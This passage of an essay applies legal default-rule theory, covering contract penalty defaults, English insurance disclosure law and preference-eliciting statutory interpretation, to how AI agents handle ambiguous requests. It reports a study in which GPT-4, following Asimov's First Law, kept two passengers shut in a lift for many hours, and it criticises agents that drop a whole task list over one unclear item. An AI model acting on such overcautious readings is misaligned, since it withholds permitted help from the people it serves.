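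Ayres and Gertner, and Bebchuk and Shavell, accepted that shippers can stay silent under a penalty default, but answered that this is neither inevitable nor necessarily common. Bebchuk and Shavell call Adler's model a natural extension of their own. Adler, in *Hadley reprise*, emphatically agreed that a penalty default can still separate types of shipper, perhaps in a broad range of circumstances, but claimed that it does so in fewer than scholars had thought. He had also removed a remark favouring the traditional approach to defaults from an earlier draft, and now considered that remark glib.

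The two sides therefore mostly agree on the theory, but they still doubt whether anyone can pick the right rule. Ayres and Gertner expressed this doubt in 1992, when they studied carriers with market power and wrote that there may be "small hope" of lawmakers finding the efficient rule in practice.

### What a user might hide from an AI

The manager's own assistant can't charge her more, so she has little reason to hide what she wants from it the way Johnston's shipper hides it from the carrier. A customer has more reason to hide it from a seller's agent. Suppose a woman is booking a room through a hotel's AI agent for the night of her sister's wedding. If she explains why the date matters, the hotel learns that she would pay a very high price. If the agent won't book until she explains, she has to choose between a higher price and no room. Customers will readily disclose facts that make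 them cheaper to serve or less eager to book, such as that they could come on another night.

Adler's argument also applies here. Someone who asks a health insurer's agent whether a policy covers a particular operation reveals that she may need it. She may prefer to buy the standard policy and hope it covers the operation, even if a different policy would suit her better and is fairly priced.

A buyer's own assistant can protect her by using information without passing it on. If she tells it about the wedding, it can reject every hotel that is too far away without mentioning the reason. She can tell it everything only if she trusts it to keep the information private, and she has less reason to trust an assistant that a retailer supplies or pays for.

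People can also be vague with their own assistants to protect their privacy. Suppose the manager is planning redundancies and her colleagues can read the agent's history. She asks it to book "a room on Friday" without saying why. The agent needs to know how many people are coming and for how long, but not why they are meeting. If it insists on the purpose, she will either reveal her plans or book the room herself.

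People may also hide a purpose that the AI would refuse to serve. Suppose the manager wants the old customer records gone because a regulator is about to ask for them. If the agent won't delete anything until she gives a reason, she can say that the records are duplicates. In Bebchuk and Shavell's model, a shipper gained nothing by lying, because its statement fixed the damages it could collect. The manager's answer doesn't bind her in this way, so the penalty gets the agent a false reason. The agent would do better to check whether the records are duplicates.

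Johnston and Adler model what follows if people have such motives, but we can't learn from their models how many users of AI assistants have them. The wedding guest and the manager are only illustrations, but they suggest a limit on what an agent should insist on knowing. It should make a user specify the details it needs to do the job, such as which records to delete, and ask for her reasons only when they would change whether or how it should do the job.

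### People with nothing to disclose

According to Adler, a penalty default is meant to get information from a party who has anticipated the disputed contingency. If all shippers assume that the carrier will pay their full losses, whatever the law says, a cap on damages can't make any of them disclose that their goods are valuable. It only leads carriers to take too little care with valuable goods.

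Adler imagines a judge who isn't sure whether shippers know the rule. The judge might reasonably award full damages, because a carrier handles many shipments and is likely to know the law and keep a record of what its customers agreed to. Full liability then becomes a sort of penalty on the carrier, which has to raise the subject if it wants a different rule. Adler notes the objection that this could stop informed shippers from revealing themselves.

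An AI agent resembles the carrier here because it is better placed than its user to know what it will do if she says nothing. It can also tell the manager about customers she has forgotten.

Even after she learns that the database contains both leftover copies and inactive customers, and understands the difference, she may have no view about the inactive customers. Psychologists call a preference "constructed" when a person forms it while answering instead of recalling one she already had. If the agent presses her, she may say "three years" because it is a round number, and the agent may then treat her hurried guess as a considered instruction.

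### When the default changes what people want

The usual theory of defaults assumes that people's preferences stay the same whichever rule the law chooses. On this view, someone who prefers delivery on Tuesday will prefer it whether the default is Tuesday or Wednesday. Korobkin tested this assumption on 151 law students at the University of Illinois who were near the end of their first year and had all taken a contracts course.

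Each student played a lawyer for NextDay, a delivery company negotiating a contract with a mail-order business called Gifts, Inc. One question was whether NextDay would be liable for all losses from a late parcel or only the foreseeable ones. NextDay's accountants were 95% sure that full liability would add between $0 and $10 to its costs per parcel.

One group of 26 students was told that the law limited NextDay's liability to foreseeable losses. They had to name the smallest increase in price per parcel for which NextDay should accept full liability. Another 28 were told that the law imposed full liability, and they had to name the largest discount that NextDay should offer to limit it. Their answers should have matched on average, because both groups were valuing the difference between the same two terms. But the first group asked for $6.96 and the second offered $4.46, so each group preferred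 the term that the law already supplied.

Korobkin then worked out what would happen if lawyers for Gifts, Inc. had the same bias. He paired every student with every possible opponent, which made 1,456 imaginary negotiations. If the default had no effect on what people wanted, about half of the pairs should have agreed to replace it. Only 432, or just under 30%, would have done so.

The students had no money at stake, so real negotiators might behave differently. To rule out bluffing, Korobkin told the students to state their true limit and explained that they would bargain for a better figure. In a related question, he asked for both the limit and the opening offer, and dropped the four students whose answers were inconsistent.

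An earlier experiment by Stewart Schwab had found no clear effect. Students representing a union or management negotiated over a clause about moving work to other plants. Teams included the clause 57% of the time when the default favoured relocation and 52% when it didn't, a difference that could easily be chance. Korobkin suggests that this may be because Schwab gave every negotiator a sheet showing exactly how many points each outcome was worth. If he is right, a default influences people most when they have to work out for themselves what a term is worth, which is the position of a user who hasn't decided what she wants.

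Korobkin concludes that penalty defaults are less attractive than their supporters believed, because once a bad term is the default, some of the people who were supposed to replace it come to like it better. He prefers terms that courts tailor to the parties, or a rule under which courts refuse to enforce a contract that doesn't address the issue. Such a rule gives people no ready-made term to grow attached to.

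This gives some support to declining to guess, since an agent that doesn't write the letter hasn't suggested what it should say. If the agent supplies a deliberately plain version, the user may keep it, even though she would have asked for something else if she had started from nothing. The deletion case is less clear, because leaving the records where they are is also an outcome, and the manager is already used to it and may never get round to changing it.

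The experiment also weakens the case for acting on a stated assumption. If the agent says it takes "old" to mean no purchases in three years, that reading becomes the default. The manager may read the message, say nothing, and be content with a standard she would not have chosen, so her silence shows that she accepts the agent's reading but not that she meant it when she made the request.

### Drafts, options and reversible steps

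A person who can't say what she wants may still recognize it when she sees it. The agent could show the manager a list of the records it would delete. She might notice a hotel chain that buys sofas every five years and realize that three years is too short. Asking her what "old" means would not have reminded her of that customer.

The test described earlier, of a side panel that lists an agent's own decisions, provides a little evidence that this works. But it had only 16 participants, too few to show whether a draft brings out people's wishes better than a question does.

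Drafts are most useful when they are quick to make and easy to discard, such as a list of records or the first paragraph of a letter. They are a poor way to settle the goal of a long task, because the agent may work for hours toward the wrong one. People also tend to accept the choices made in a draft, as they do with defaults. Someone who receives a finished formal letter may correct a few words and never consider whether a friendly one would have been better.

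Showing several options reduces this pull, as long as the agent doesn't mark one as the standard choice. It could offer the manager three lists: the leftover copies alone, the copies plus customers who have been inactive for seven years, and the copies plus those inactive for three. She can then compare what she would lose under each. A user who knows what she wants but would rather not explain why can also choose an option without giving her reasons.

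But offering options can also hurt the person choosing. Johnston describes a carrier with market power that offers a menu of prices and levels of cover so that shippers reveal what delivery is worth to them. To stop shippers with a lot at stake from picking the cheap contract, the carrier deliberately makes it worse, for example by leaving out cover that shippers with less at stake would have liked. A hotel's agent could do the same with its cheapest room. The manager's own agent has no reason to make an option worse, but it can still leave out the one she would have wanted, so it should let her reject all three.

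Sometimes neither a draft nor a list will help, because the decision depends on something nobody knows yet. The manager may not know whether the repairs department ever looks at the records of inactive customers. The agent could move those records to an archive for three months and count how often someone asks for one. The manager could then base her decision on that count. If the agent had instead refused to act until she defined "old", she would have had to invent a definition.

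A reversible step needs a date for reviewing the result. Without one, the archive becomes the status quo, and the manager may approve its permanent deletion a year later simply because the records are already archived. The agent should therefore ask her again at the end of the three months, tell her how many requests there were, and keep the archive if she doesn't reply.

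## Insurance law: from volunteering facts to answering questions

The sales manager can't warn her agent about a fact if she doesn't realize it matters. People who apply for insurance have the same problem. They know more than the insurer about their health, houses and ships, but the insurer knows which facts about them affect the risk. For most of the past 250 years, English law made applicants volunteer what they knew. Since 2013, it has left insurers to ask consumers for the facts they want, but businesses must still volunteer them.

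### The duty to volunteer

In *Carter v. Boehm* (1766), George Carter, the governor of a British fort in Sumatra, had insured against its capture by a European enemy. The French captured it in 1760, and the insurer, Charles Boehm, refused to pay because Carter hadn't told him how weak the fort was or that the French might attack. Lord Mansfield, the Chief Justice, explained that the insured usually knows the facts that determine a risk, and that the insurer has to trust him not to hide them. But Carter won. Mansfield held that an insurer in London could judge the course of the war for himself, and that Boehm had accepted the risk without asking about the state of the fort.

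Parliament put the duty into statute in section 18 of the Marine Insurance Act 1906 (reproduced in the Irish Statute Book). The applicant "must disclose to the insurer, before the contract is concluded, every material circumstance" that he knows or ought to know in the ordinary course of business. A circumstance is material if it would influence a prudent insurer in setting the premium or deciding whether to take the risk. If the applicant leaves one out, the insurer may "avoid" the contract, treating it as if it had never existed. Courts applied the same rules to all kinds of insurance.

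The Act also lost some of the balance in Mansfield's judgment. Davey (2025), in *Fair presentation of the risk in the twenty-first century*, notes that in 1896 the Court of Appeal had let an applicant satisfy the duty by saying enough to show the insurer that it ought to ask for more. The drafters left this rule out, so section 18 appeared to let an insurer wait for disclosure without asking questions.

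The duty works much like the cap on damages in *Hadley*. The person with the facts bears the loss if they keep quiet, and the insurer can treat silent applicants as ordinary risks. The duty can also save effort. A PricewaterhouseCoopers study estimated that only a quarter of people applying for life or illness cover had anything to disclose. If they speak up, the other applicants needn't answer any questions.

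But the penalty is much harsher than in *Hadley*. A shipper who says nothing about an unusually large loss can still recover an ordinary one, while an applicant who leaves out a material fact has no cover and usually gets only her premium back.

Davey reports the usual defence of the duty: it spares insurers from investigating for themselves, so they can agree contracts quickly and informally. He suspects that this partly reverses cause and effect, because insurers may have adopted this way of working only because the law protected them. Other markets in risk have developed without such a duty.

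### Applicants who did not know what mattered

When Mrs Lambert renewed the insurance on her family's jewellery, the insurer didn't ask about her husband's criminal convictions and she didn't mention them. She later claimed £311 for lost jewellery. In 1975, the Court of Appeal held that the insurer could avoid the policy, because a prudent insurer would have wanted to know about a recent conviction. Mr Justice Mackenna thought she was unlikely to have realized this, since she was "not an underwriter". He added that the company would be acting decently if it paid her anyway.

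Her case appears in *Consumer Insurance Law* (2009), a report by the Law Commission and the Scottish Law Commission, the public bodies that recommend law reform in Britain. The Commissions found that most consumers didn't know they had to volunteer anything, and that those who did had little idea what an insurer would find relevant. The threat of losing the whole policy couldn't make people disclose a fact they didn't recognize as important. The Multiple Sclerosis Society told the Commissions about people who had lost claims because they hadn't reported early symptoms, such as pins and needles, that nearly everyone has at some time.

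Some insurers and regulators told customers to disclose everything, however irrelevant. The Commissions considered this impractical because applicants can't write out their life histories, and insurers wouldn't have the staff to read them.

The harm extended beyond people who lost claims. Consultants estimated that insurers had refused 11% of critical illness claims because of problems with the application, with rates at individual companies ranging from 3% to 17%. After bad publicity, sales of separate critical illness policies fell from 86,000 to 44,000 in a year, though the reinsurer Swiss Re attributed part of the fall to higher premiums.

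By then, the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles consumers' complaints, had stopped enforcing the duty to volunteer. The Commissions read 47 of its recent decisions on non-disclosure. Only five involved an insurer relying on the customer's failure to mention something it hadn't asked about. In 15, the Commissions thought at least one of the insurer's questions was unclear. The sample was small and weighted towards difficult cases, but it suggests that if questions replace the duty to volunteer, insurers may still ask unclear ones.

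On one form, applicants had to state whether they had consulted "a doctor, psychiatrist, consultant, clinic, osteopath etc" in the past seven years. Such questions also burden people unequally. British women aged 16 to 44 saw a family doctor five times a year on average, and men of the same age twice, so to answer a question covering three years, the average woman had to remember 15 visits and the average man six.

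### What insurers objected to

Most insurers agreed that the old rule was wrong for consumers. Of the 39 insurers and insurance organisations that responded to the Commissions, only four opposed reform. The industry's trade body, the Association of British Insurers, argued that a new statute was unnecessary because insurers wouldn't rely on their strict rights, and because industry codes and regulators could adapt faster than Parliament.

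The Commissions answered that the ombudsman could make binding awards only up to £100,000 and sent some disputes to court, where judges had to apply the 1906 rules. Insurers also did not always give up their rights. One motor insurer, which had written to the Commissions in support of abolishing the duty to volunteer information, told a charity for people with convictions that its customers must disclose convictions it never asked about.

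Insurers had more success with objections to particular proposals. The Commissions had considered stopping life insurers from relying on a careless answer once a policy was five years old. Most life insurers replied that customers would then take less care over the form, and the Commissions dropped the idea.

Asking better questions also costs money. PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated that it would add two or three minutes to issuing a policy and cost a total of £20 million to £80 million a year for home, motor and similar insurance. The Commissions lowered the estimate to between £5 million and £20 million, or at most 0.1% of premiums, because only the quarter of customers with something to report would give insurers extra information to process. The lower estimate is reasonable for renewal letters, which customers can ignore if nothing has changed, but less so for telephone calls, where every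 customer has to listen to the questions and answer them.

### Making the insurer ask

The *Consumer Insurance (Disclosure and Representations) Act 2012* followed the Commissions' draft. It replaces the consumer's old duties with a duty "to take reasonable care not to make a misrepresentation to the insurer". Consumers must answer questions carefully and honestly, but they don't have to volunteer information. The rule is mandatory, so an insurer can't use its contract to put a consumer in a worse position than the Act does.

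Under the 2012 Act, an insurer that fails to ask about a fact has to pay the claim even if the fact would have changed its decision. The penalty for silence therefore now falls on the insurer instead of the policyholder, which gives insurers a reason to work out which facts matter to them and ask about those facts in their forms.

Insurers may still ask general questions, at their own risk. The Commissions discuss a form with the question "are there any other hazards we should know about?" A customer who makes fireworks at home should mention it, because anyone would see that it matters, but one who lives near a river may reasonably not think to mention that. An insurer that wants to know about flood risk should therefore ask about rivers.

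How much care a customer must take depends partly on how the insurer asks. In one ombudsman case, a woman applying by telephone hesitated when asked how much she had claimed for a burst pipe, and eventually suggested £7,000 or £8,000. The actual figure was £12,800, and the insurer avoided her policy. The Commissions thought her hesitation should have alerted the insurer, which hadn't asked her to check her records. Under the 2012 Act, a customer's particular circumstances also count if the insurer knew or ought to have known about them, but a dishonest answer is always treated as careless.

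The Association of British Insurers asked what would happen if an insurer wrote to a customer before renewal, listed what it knew about her, asked whether anything had changed, and heard nothing. The Association didn't want to delay the renewal, because a driver whose cover lapsed might be breaking the law. Under the Act, a failure to respond can count as a misrepresentation, depending on whether the silence was reasonable. The Commissions thought it might be reasonable if the letter was confusing or gave no adequate way to reply.

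Other countries have made similar changes. Section 19 of Germany's Insurance Contract Act of 2008 requires applicants to disclose material facts that the insurer has asked about in text form, which includes email. The insurer must also warn them in text form of what may happen if they don't, according to CMS's *Insurance law and regulation in Germany*. Australia adopted the British consumer duty in 2021, according to *Insurance contract law reform firmly back on the agenda*. New Zealand passed its own version in 2024, which will take effect on 15 November 2027, according to MBIE's *Insurance contract law review*. The government introduced the bill because consumers were losing claims after innocently leaving out things they didn't know they had to disclose, according to its explanation published by New Zealand Legislation. Anthony Harper's *The Contracts of Insurance Act 2024* notes that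 insurers there will have to take reasonable steps to explain the duty and the consequences of breaching it.

### Proportionate remedies

The British reform also changed what a mistake costs. An honest and careful customer who gives a wrong answer keeps her full cover. One who lies or is reckless can lose it all. For a careless mistake, the insurer gets a proportionate remedy, based on what it would have done if it had known the truth. If it would have refused to insure her at all, it can still avoid the policy. If it would have charged more, it pays

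claim × premium charged ÷ premium it would have charged.

If an insurer with full information would have excluded some risk, it can apply that exclusion to the claim. The Commissions describe a woman who carelessly failed to mention hearing loss and later developed leukaemia. Had her insurer known, it would have excluded hearing problems and covered everything else. The old law let it refuse the leukaemia claim, although the ombudsman made it pay, and the new law requires it to pay.

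Suppose an insurer charges £300 a year to cover houses with a 3% chance of a £10,000 loss, and £600 where the chance is 6%, ignoring its overheads. A customer with a riskier house carelessly leaves out the fact that makes it riskier, and so pays £300. If the insurer always discovers the omission when she claims, her policy is worth the following amounts:

| Remedy | What she receives after a loss | Average value per year |
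|---|---|---|
| None | £10,000 | £600 |
| Proportionate payment | £5,000 | £300 |
| Avoidance, with her premium returned | £300 | £18 |

A proportionate payment gives her what she paid for. If the insurer avoids the policy instead, she has paid £300 for something worth £18, and the insurer gains from her mistake.

But insurers don't discover every omission. If this one has an even chance of going unnoticed, a proportionate remedy makes her policy worth £450, so she does better by omitting the fact than by disclosing it. If the insurer could avoid the policy for a deliberate lie and give no refund, the policy would be worth only £300. A proportionate remedy is fair to people who make mistakes, but it gives people who would conceal something less reason to disclose it. The law therefore needs to distinguish carelessness from lying, which requires evidence of what the customer was thinking.

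### Why businesses still speak first

Parliament still requires businesses to volunteer facts to insurers. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's *Insurance Contract Law* (2014) argues that this duty helps the British market cover large and unusual risks efficiently. An insurer can write a standard form for family cars, but it may not know what to ask about a chemical works or a fleet of salvage ships.

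The old duty had worked badly for businesses too. In a 2010 survey of risk managers, 31% said an insurer had raised non-disclosure against them in the past five years. The worst problems were at companies with a turnover between £50 million and £5 billion, although the Commissions had expected small firms to suffer most. Small firms usually bought standard policies and filled in forms with specific questions. Large firms had to work out for themselves what a prudent insurer would want to know, and which of their thousands of employees knew it. Some sent insurers huge quantities of unsorted documents to be safe. Some insurers asked no questions until a claim arrived and then looked for omissions.

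Under the *Insurance Act 2015*, a business must make a "fair presentation of the risk". It must disclose every material circumstance it knows or ought to know or, failing that, disclose enough to alert a prudent insurer that it needs to ask more. The second option restores the 1896 ruling. The disclosure must also be reasonably clear and accessible, which rules out handing over a mass of unsorted documents. Careless breaches lead to proportionate remedies, as they do for consumers. These rules are defaults. Under the altering rule, an insurer that wants stricter terms must state them clearly and draw them to the customer's attention.

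A business needn't disclose what the insurer already knows or ought to know, unless the insurer asks. In a 2023 case that Davey describes, the policy named the wrong company, but a claims team had dealt with the right one four times. Although the insurer had no system for passing this information to its underwriters, who decide which risks to accept, the court treated them as knowing it.

An insurer also can't always rely on an omission that had nothing to do with how it assessed the risk. One insurer priced a waste company's cover using only the sum insured, the type of trade and the record of past losses. A junior underwriter misclassified the trade and charged too little. The company had failed to disclose that an earlier insurer had imposed special terms, and the insurer argued that disclosure would have sent the file to a senior colleague, who would have spotted the mistake. The Court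 of Appeal decided in 2021 that this wasn't enough, because the omission had to be an effective cause of the terms the insurer offered.

### Who should speak first to an AI

The Commissions say of business insurance, "The policyholder knows the facts; the insurer knows which facts are relevant." The history of consumer insurance suggests that whoever knows which facts matter should have the duty to speak first, even if someone else knows the facts.

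In the customer records example, the agent can see that "old" has more than one possible meaning. The manager knows which one she intends but may not realize that there is a question. The agent should therefore ask first, rather than expect her to volunteer a definition as the 1906 Act required Mrs Lambert to volunteer facts.

The argument is strongest for routine work. An insurer learns from thousands of claims which facts predict a fire, and an assistant that often books flights can learn that people care about the airport and the arrival time. The argument is weaker when a task depends on the user's particular circumstances. Suppose one of the inactive customers is suing the furniture company over a collapsed sofa, and the company must keep his record. The manager knows this and can see why it matters, but the agent has no reason to ask about lawsuits. Agents in the *AM-Bench* tests also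 seldom asked about missing rules. A duty to ask can't bring out facts like these, so the business rule fits better and the manager should volunteer them.

The agent can help her by asking, "Is there anything about these records I should know before I delete them?" The fireworks example suggests that if she says no, the agent can reasonably assume there is no lawsuit, but not that no other department uses the records, because she may not know that one does or see why it matters.

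She also shouldn't have to explain everything before the agent takes some responsibility for finding out the rest. If she writes "delete the old records, but be careful with the Henderson account", she has said enough to show that something is unusual, and the agent should ask what it is, as an insurer must when a business has put it on notice. What she told the agent in earlier conversations counts too, as the claims team's knowledge did in the 2023 case.

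An agent that makes users volunteer everything will also get document dumps, as insurers did. A manager who has twice lost time because she left something out may paste in her whole inbox. A language model can read an inbox much faster than an underwriter can, so the wasted effort matters less than it did to insurers. But the inbox may contain confidential messages unrelated to the task, and the agent would still have to work out which messages are relevant.

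The penalty should also be proportionate to the missing information. An agent that abandons the manager's whole list of tasks because one is unclear is acting like the insurer that refused a leukaemia claim over an undisclosed hearing problem.

The analogy breaks down because an AI agent, unlike an insurer, loses nothing when it fails to ask. An insurer that fails to ask a consumer about a relevant fact has to pay her claim, so it has a reason to improve its forms. If an agent fails to ask and deletes the wrong records, the manager and her customers bear most of the loss. Requiring the AI to ask will therefore have little effect unless the people who can change its behavior bear some of that loss. A developer could penalize the model for such failures in training, or a provider could promise to restore the records at its own expense.

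## Reading unclear statutes so that the legislature responds

A court that finds a statute unclear can't ask the legislature a question and wait for the answer. It has to decide the case, and its reading then governs everyone unless the legislature passes a new statute. In *Preference-Eliciting Statutory Default Rules* (2002), the legal scholar Einer Elhauge argued that courts should sometimes pick a reading because the legislature is likely to correct it if it is wrong. He made this part of a general theory of unclear statutes in *Statutory Default Rules* (2008).

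### Estimate first, provoke second

Elhauge thinks judges can still act as the legislature's honest agents when a statute's text and history don't settle a question, though many scholars believe judges then have to rely on their own views of good policy. In his view, judges should try to satisfy "enactable preferences", meaning the policies that the legislature would pass if it took up the question. A policy that most members like isn't enactable if a committee would block it.

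He has courts work through four steps:

1. Follow the current legislature's preferences, if an agency's decision or a later statute reliably shows them.
2. Otherwise, estimate what the legislature that passed the statute wanted.
3. If both are very uncertain, consider a reading that will make the legislature respond.
4. If that won't work either, fall back on state law, or on constitutional and common law principles.

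A court that estimates what the legislature wants is setting something like a majoritarian default, and a court that tries to provoke the legislature to respond is setting something like a penalty default. But contracting parties have to replace a default before they sign, while a legislature can also respond after a court has ruled.

The best estimate of what the legislature wants isn't always the most likely reading. In one of Elhauge's examples, there is a 40% chance that the legislature would want a right-wing reading, 35% a left-wing one and 25% a moderate one. If the moderate reading is one step from each extreme, then on average the right-wing reading is 0.95 steps from what the legislature wants, the left-wing reading 1.05 and the moderate reading 0.75. The court should therefore choose the moderate reading, even though it is the least likely to be exactly right.

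Garrett (2009), in *Preferences, Laws, and Default Rules*, a review of the book, quotes the three conditions that Elhauge sets for provoking a response:

1. "Estimated enactable preferences are unclear."
2. "Significant differential odds of legislative correction exist." The legislature must be much likelier to correct one reading than the other.
3. "Any interim costs from lowering immediate expected political satisfaction are acceptable." The harm done before the correction must be tolerable.

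Suppose a statute punishes anyone who "carries" a gun during a drug deal, and a court has to decide whether this covers a gun locked in the boot of a car. The court thinks it 60% likely that Congress would want the broad reading, which covers the gun. If the court wrongly chooses the broad reading, defendants will have little success in getting it changed. If it wrongly chooses the narrow one, prosecutors probably will succeed. With made-up odds of correction, the results are:

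| Reading | Chance it is wrong | Chance of correction if wrong | Chance it is wrong and stays wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 40% | 5% | 38% |
| Narrow | 60% | 80% | 12% |

The narrow reading is the better choice even though Congress probably wanted the broad one. This depends on all three conditions. If the court were 90% sure that Congress wanted the broad reading, the narrow one would have an 18% chance of staying wrong and the broad one less than 10%. The broad reading would also be better if Congress corrected fewer than about 37% of wrong narrow readings. The choice also depends on how long corrections take. If they take two years, the law will be wrong for an average of 2.2 of the first ten years under the narrow reading and 3.8 under the broad one. If they take more than about five and a half years, the broad reading is better.

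### The rule of lenity

Elhauge's main example is the rule of lenity. Wilson (2021), in *The Law of Lenity*, describes it as an ancient rule that courts must find for criminal defendants charged under ambiguous statutes. The traditional reasons for it are that people deserve fair warning of what is a crime, and that legislatures, not judges, should define crimes. But Shadgett (2022), in *Unified Approach to Lenity*, concedes that reading criminal statutes narrowly may go against what Congress wants, which is a problem for anyone who thinks courts should carry out the legislature's wishes.

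Elhauge answers that a narrow reading burdens prosecutors, who can get the law changed, while a broad reading burdens people accused of crimes, who usually can't. The narrow reading is therefore more likely to lead Congress to make its wishes clear. Legislators who expect courts to read criminal statutes narrowly also have a reason to draft them more precisely.

On this account, lenity serves mainly to make the legislature say what it wants, not to protect defendants. In *Hamdan*, the Supreme Court read statutes in favour of the trial rights of detainees at Guantanamo Bay, and Congress soon overrode the decision. Elhauge counts the override as a success because it established what Congress wanted, even though the detainees lost the trial rights they had won.

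He also cites *TVA v. Hill* (1978), in which the Supreme Court stopped work on a dam to protect the snail darter, an endangered fish. Congress responded by creating a procedure for exempting some projects. But Garrett points out that both the majority and the dissent had called on Congress to act. The case may therefore show that legislatures respond to a plain request, especially when a ruling has halted a project such as a dam.

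Courts don't apply lenity consistently enough to give legislators a strong reason to draft clearly. Johnson (2025) describes the current practice as partial and largely ad hoc, and argues that for most criminal statutes the principle that Congress must define crimes clearly has been lost.

### How often Congress responds

In *Congressional Overrides of Supreme Court Statutory Interpretation Decisions, 1967–2011*, Christiansen and Eskridge (2014) looked for statutes that reversed one of the Supreme Court's readings or changed its result or consequences. They found 286 such overrides, affecting 275 decisions. Overrides peaked in the 1990s and fell steeply after 1998.

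A 2013 study by Richard Hasen had dated the decline from 1991. Hasen searched congressional committee reports, as Eskridge had in an earlier study. Christiansen and Eskridge also traced the later history of each decision in a legal database and found many overrides that the reports had missed. They argue that committee reports became a poor guide to major legislation after 1990. Still, Hasen's study and theirs both found far fewer overrides in the 2000s.

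Hasen blamed the decline in overrides on growing polarization between the parties, according to Election Law Blog. Christiansen and Eskridge largely agreed but expected overrides to recover, as SCOTUSblog reports. They proposed *Vance v. Ball State University* (2013) as a test. The Court had narrowed workers' protection against harassment in that case, and Justice Ginsburg's dissent asked Congress to reverse the decision. Christiansen and Eskridge wrote that if Congress failed to do so by the end of the decade, this would suggest a lasting decline, and Congress did not reverse it.

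Garrett reports Elhauge's calculation, from older data, that Congress overrides only 6% to 8% of the Supreme Court's readings of statutes. Elhauge replies that most decisions aren't meant to provoke a response from Congress. He suggests that Congress might override 60% to 90% of those that are, but he has no data for this estimate. Garrett doubts it, because courts often use the rules that Elhauge classifies as provoking a response.

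The evidence on who obtains overrides supports Elhauge better. The Justice Department or another federal agency was noticeably involved in 70% of the overrides that Christiansen and Eskridge found, and the agency's view prevailed in three-quarters of those. Very few overrides helped prisoners or poor people. Prosecutors therefore seem much better placed than defendants to get Congress to correct a court's mistake. But women and racial minorities did better in Congress than in the courts, so a judge can't assume that a disadvantaged group has no influence in Congress.

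The large majority of overrides also updated old policies, often years or decades after the decision, rather than quickly correcting it. Even an override may not settle the matter, because courts often keep relying on precedents that Congress has replaced, according to *How Courts Do and Don't Respond to Statutory Overrides*.

The case for using lenity to provoke Congress is therefore weaker than it was in the 1990s. Prosecutors still have an advantage in obtaining overrides, but it matters less when Congress passes few of them.

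### Harm while nobody corrects the error

An uncorrected reading can do harm for years. In 2000, the Supreme Court held that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no authority over cigarettes. According to Garrett, Elhauge's conditions arguably favoured the opposite ruling. Tobacco companies were strong enough to block a bill giving the FDA this power, and to get Congress to reconsider if the Court had ruled against them. The proposed rules covered advertising, labels and sales to children, so the companies could have tolerated them in the meantime. Congress did not give the FDA authority over tobacco until 2009, nine years after the ruling.

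Garrett also doubts that judges can estimate how likely a correction is or how long it will take. They would have to compare the power of interest groups, and a trial about one defendant produces little evidence on that. Elhauge replies that a court's choice affects the chance of correction whether or not the judge thinks about it, so ignoring the question helps only if judges' estimates are worse than random. He adds that judges don't need to make these estimates in each case, because established rules such as lenity already settle much of the question. This is a good answer for lenity, since there is evidence that prosecutors have the political advantage. It is less convincing for rules about grammar and lists, which Elhauge also includes, because courts say they use those rules to work out what a statute means.

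Sometimes the legislature has no preference to reveal. As Garrett notes, legislators may choose vague words because they can't agree on precise ones. A provocative ruling then reopens a dispute they already failed to settle, and the ruling may stand only because they still can't agree.

### Choosing an error that someone will fix

Elhauge's theory suggests a lesson for anyone who has to guess: choose the error that will be noticed by someone able to fix it.

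Suppose the furniture company's AI agent for customer service has a rule to "give refunds for serious faults". A customer complains that her new sofa squeaks. If the agent refuses a refund the company would have wanted to give, she may give up, and the sales manager will never hear about it. If the agent gives a refund the company wouldn't have wanted, the payment will appear in the accounts, and the manager can rewrite the rule. The customer is therefore in the defendant's position and the company in the prosecutor's, so when the agent has no good idea which reading the company prefers, it should lean towards the refund.

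The same conditions apply to the agent. If the manager has refused refunds for squeaks before, the agent should refuse them too. If she never checks the accounts, she is no more likely to notice an unwanted refund than a wrongly refused one. The agent also shouldn't refund hundreds of sofas at full price while it waits for her to notice.

Unlike a court, the agent can also ask, so it should tell the manager that the rule is unclear and use the generous reading only until she answers. Even for courts, Christiansen and Eskridge found that Congress was more likely to override a decision when a justice had invited it to. They propose a formal process in which six justices could refer an issue to Congress, and a bill to resolve it would get a faster vote.

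### Ambiguous rules for AI

Developers' written guidance raises the same problem on a larger scale, because one unclear rule can affect every conversation a model has. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-4 controlled an imaginary lift under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm. Two passengers wanted to go to the lobby during a deadly epidemic, and GPT-4 kept them shut in the lift. It still kept the doors closed when told that eight hours had passed, and it suggested contacting the building's management only after sixteen. The passengers noticed the error at once, but they couldn't change the rule.

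To measure how ambiguous such rules are, He and colleagues adapted 56 rules from an earlier version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude. They had five openly available language models judge whether replies in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that a reply must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", at least one model disagreed in over 85% of them.

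He and colleagues measured disagreement by the entropy of the judgements, which is 0 if all the judges agree and 1 if they split evenly. They tested two remedies on 5,000 WildChat conversations, using for each the five rules that had caused the most disagreement in that remedy's setting.

One remedy was to tell the five models how to interpret the rules, without changing the rules themselves. The researchers adapted 12 strategies from principles that courts use, such as reading a rule narrowly or according to its broad purpose. For each rule, disagreement was highest or nearly highest when the models had no strategy. But no strategy worked for every rule. Most helped with a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, while only one clearly helped with the rule about humanity's benefit.

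The other remedy rewrote the rules. A single model judged each conversation 12 times, once with each strategy, and a smaller model revised the rule to make those judgements agree. In one version, the smaller model received a prompt with examples of difficult conversations. In another, reinforcement learning rewarded it for agreement among the judgements and for making few changes to the text. The best revisions nearly eliminated disagreement:

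| Original rule | Revised rule | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Don't promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect everyone's privacy, property and other rights | Don't infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | Include nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimize threats to humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
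| Minimize long-term risks for humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce them | 0.337 | 0.016 |

Most of the seven people who checked the revisions thought that these five had not substantially changed the rules' meaning. The revisions made by prompting alone did worse. One turned the rule about long-term risks into a requirement to include an original song or rhyme that promotes safety.

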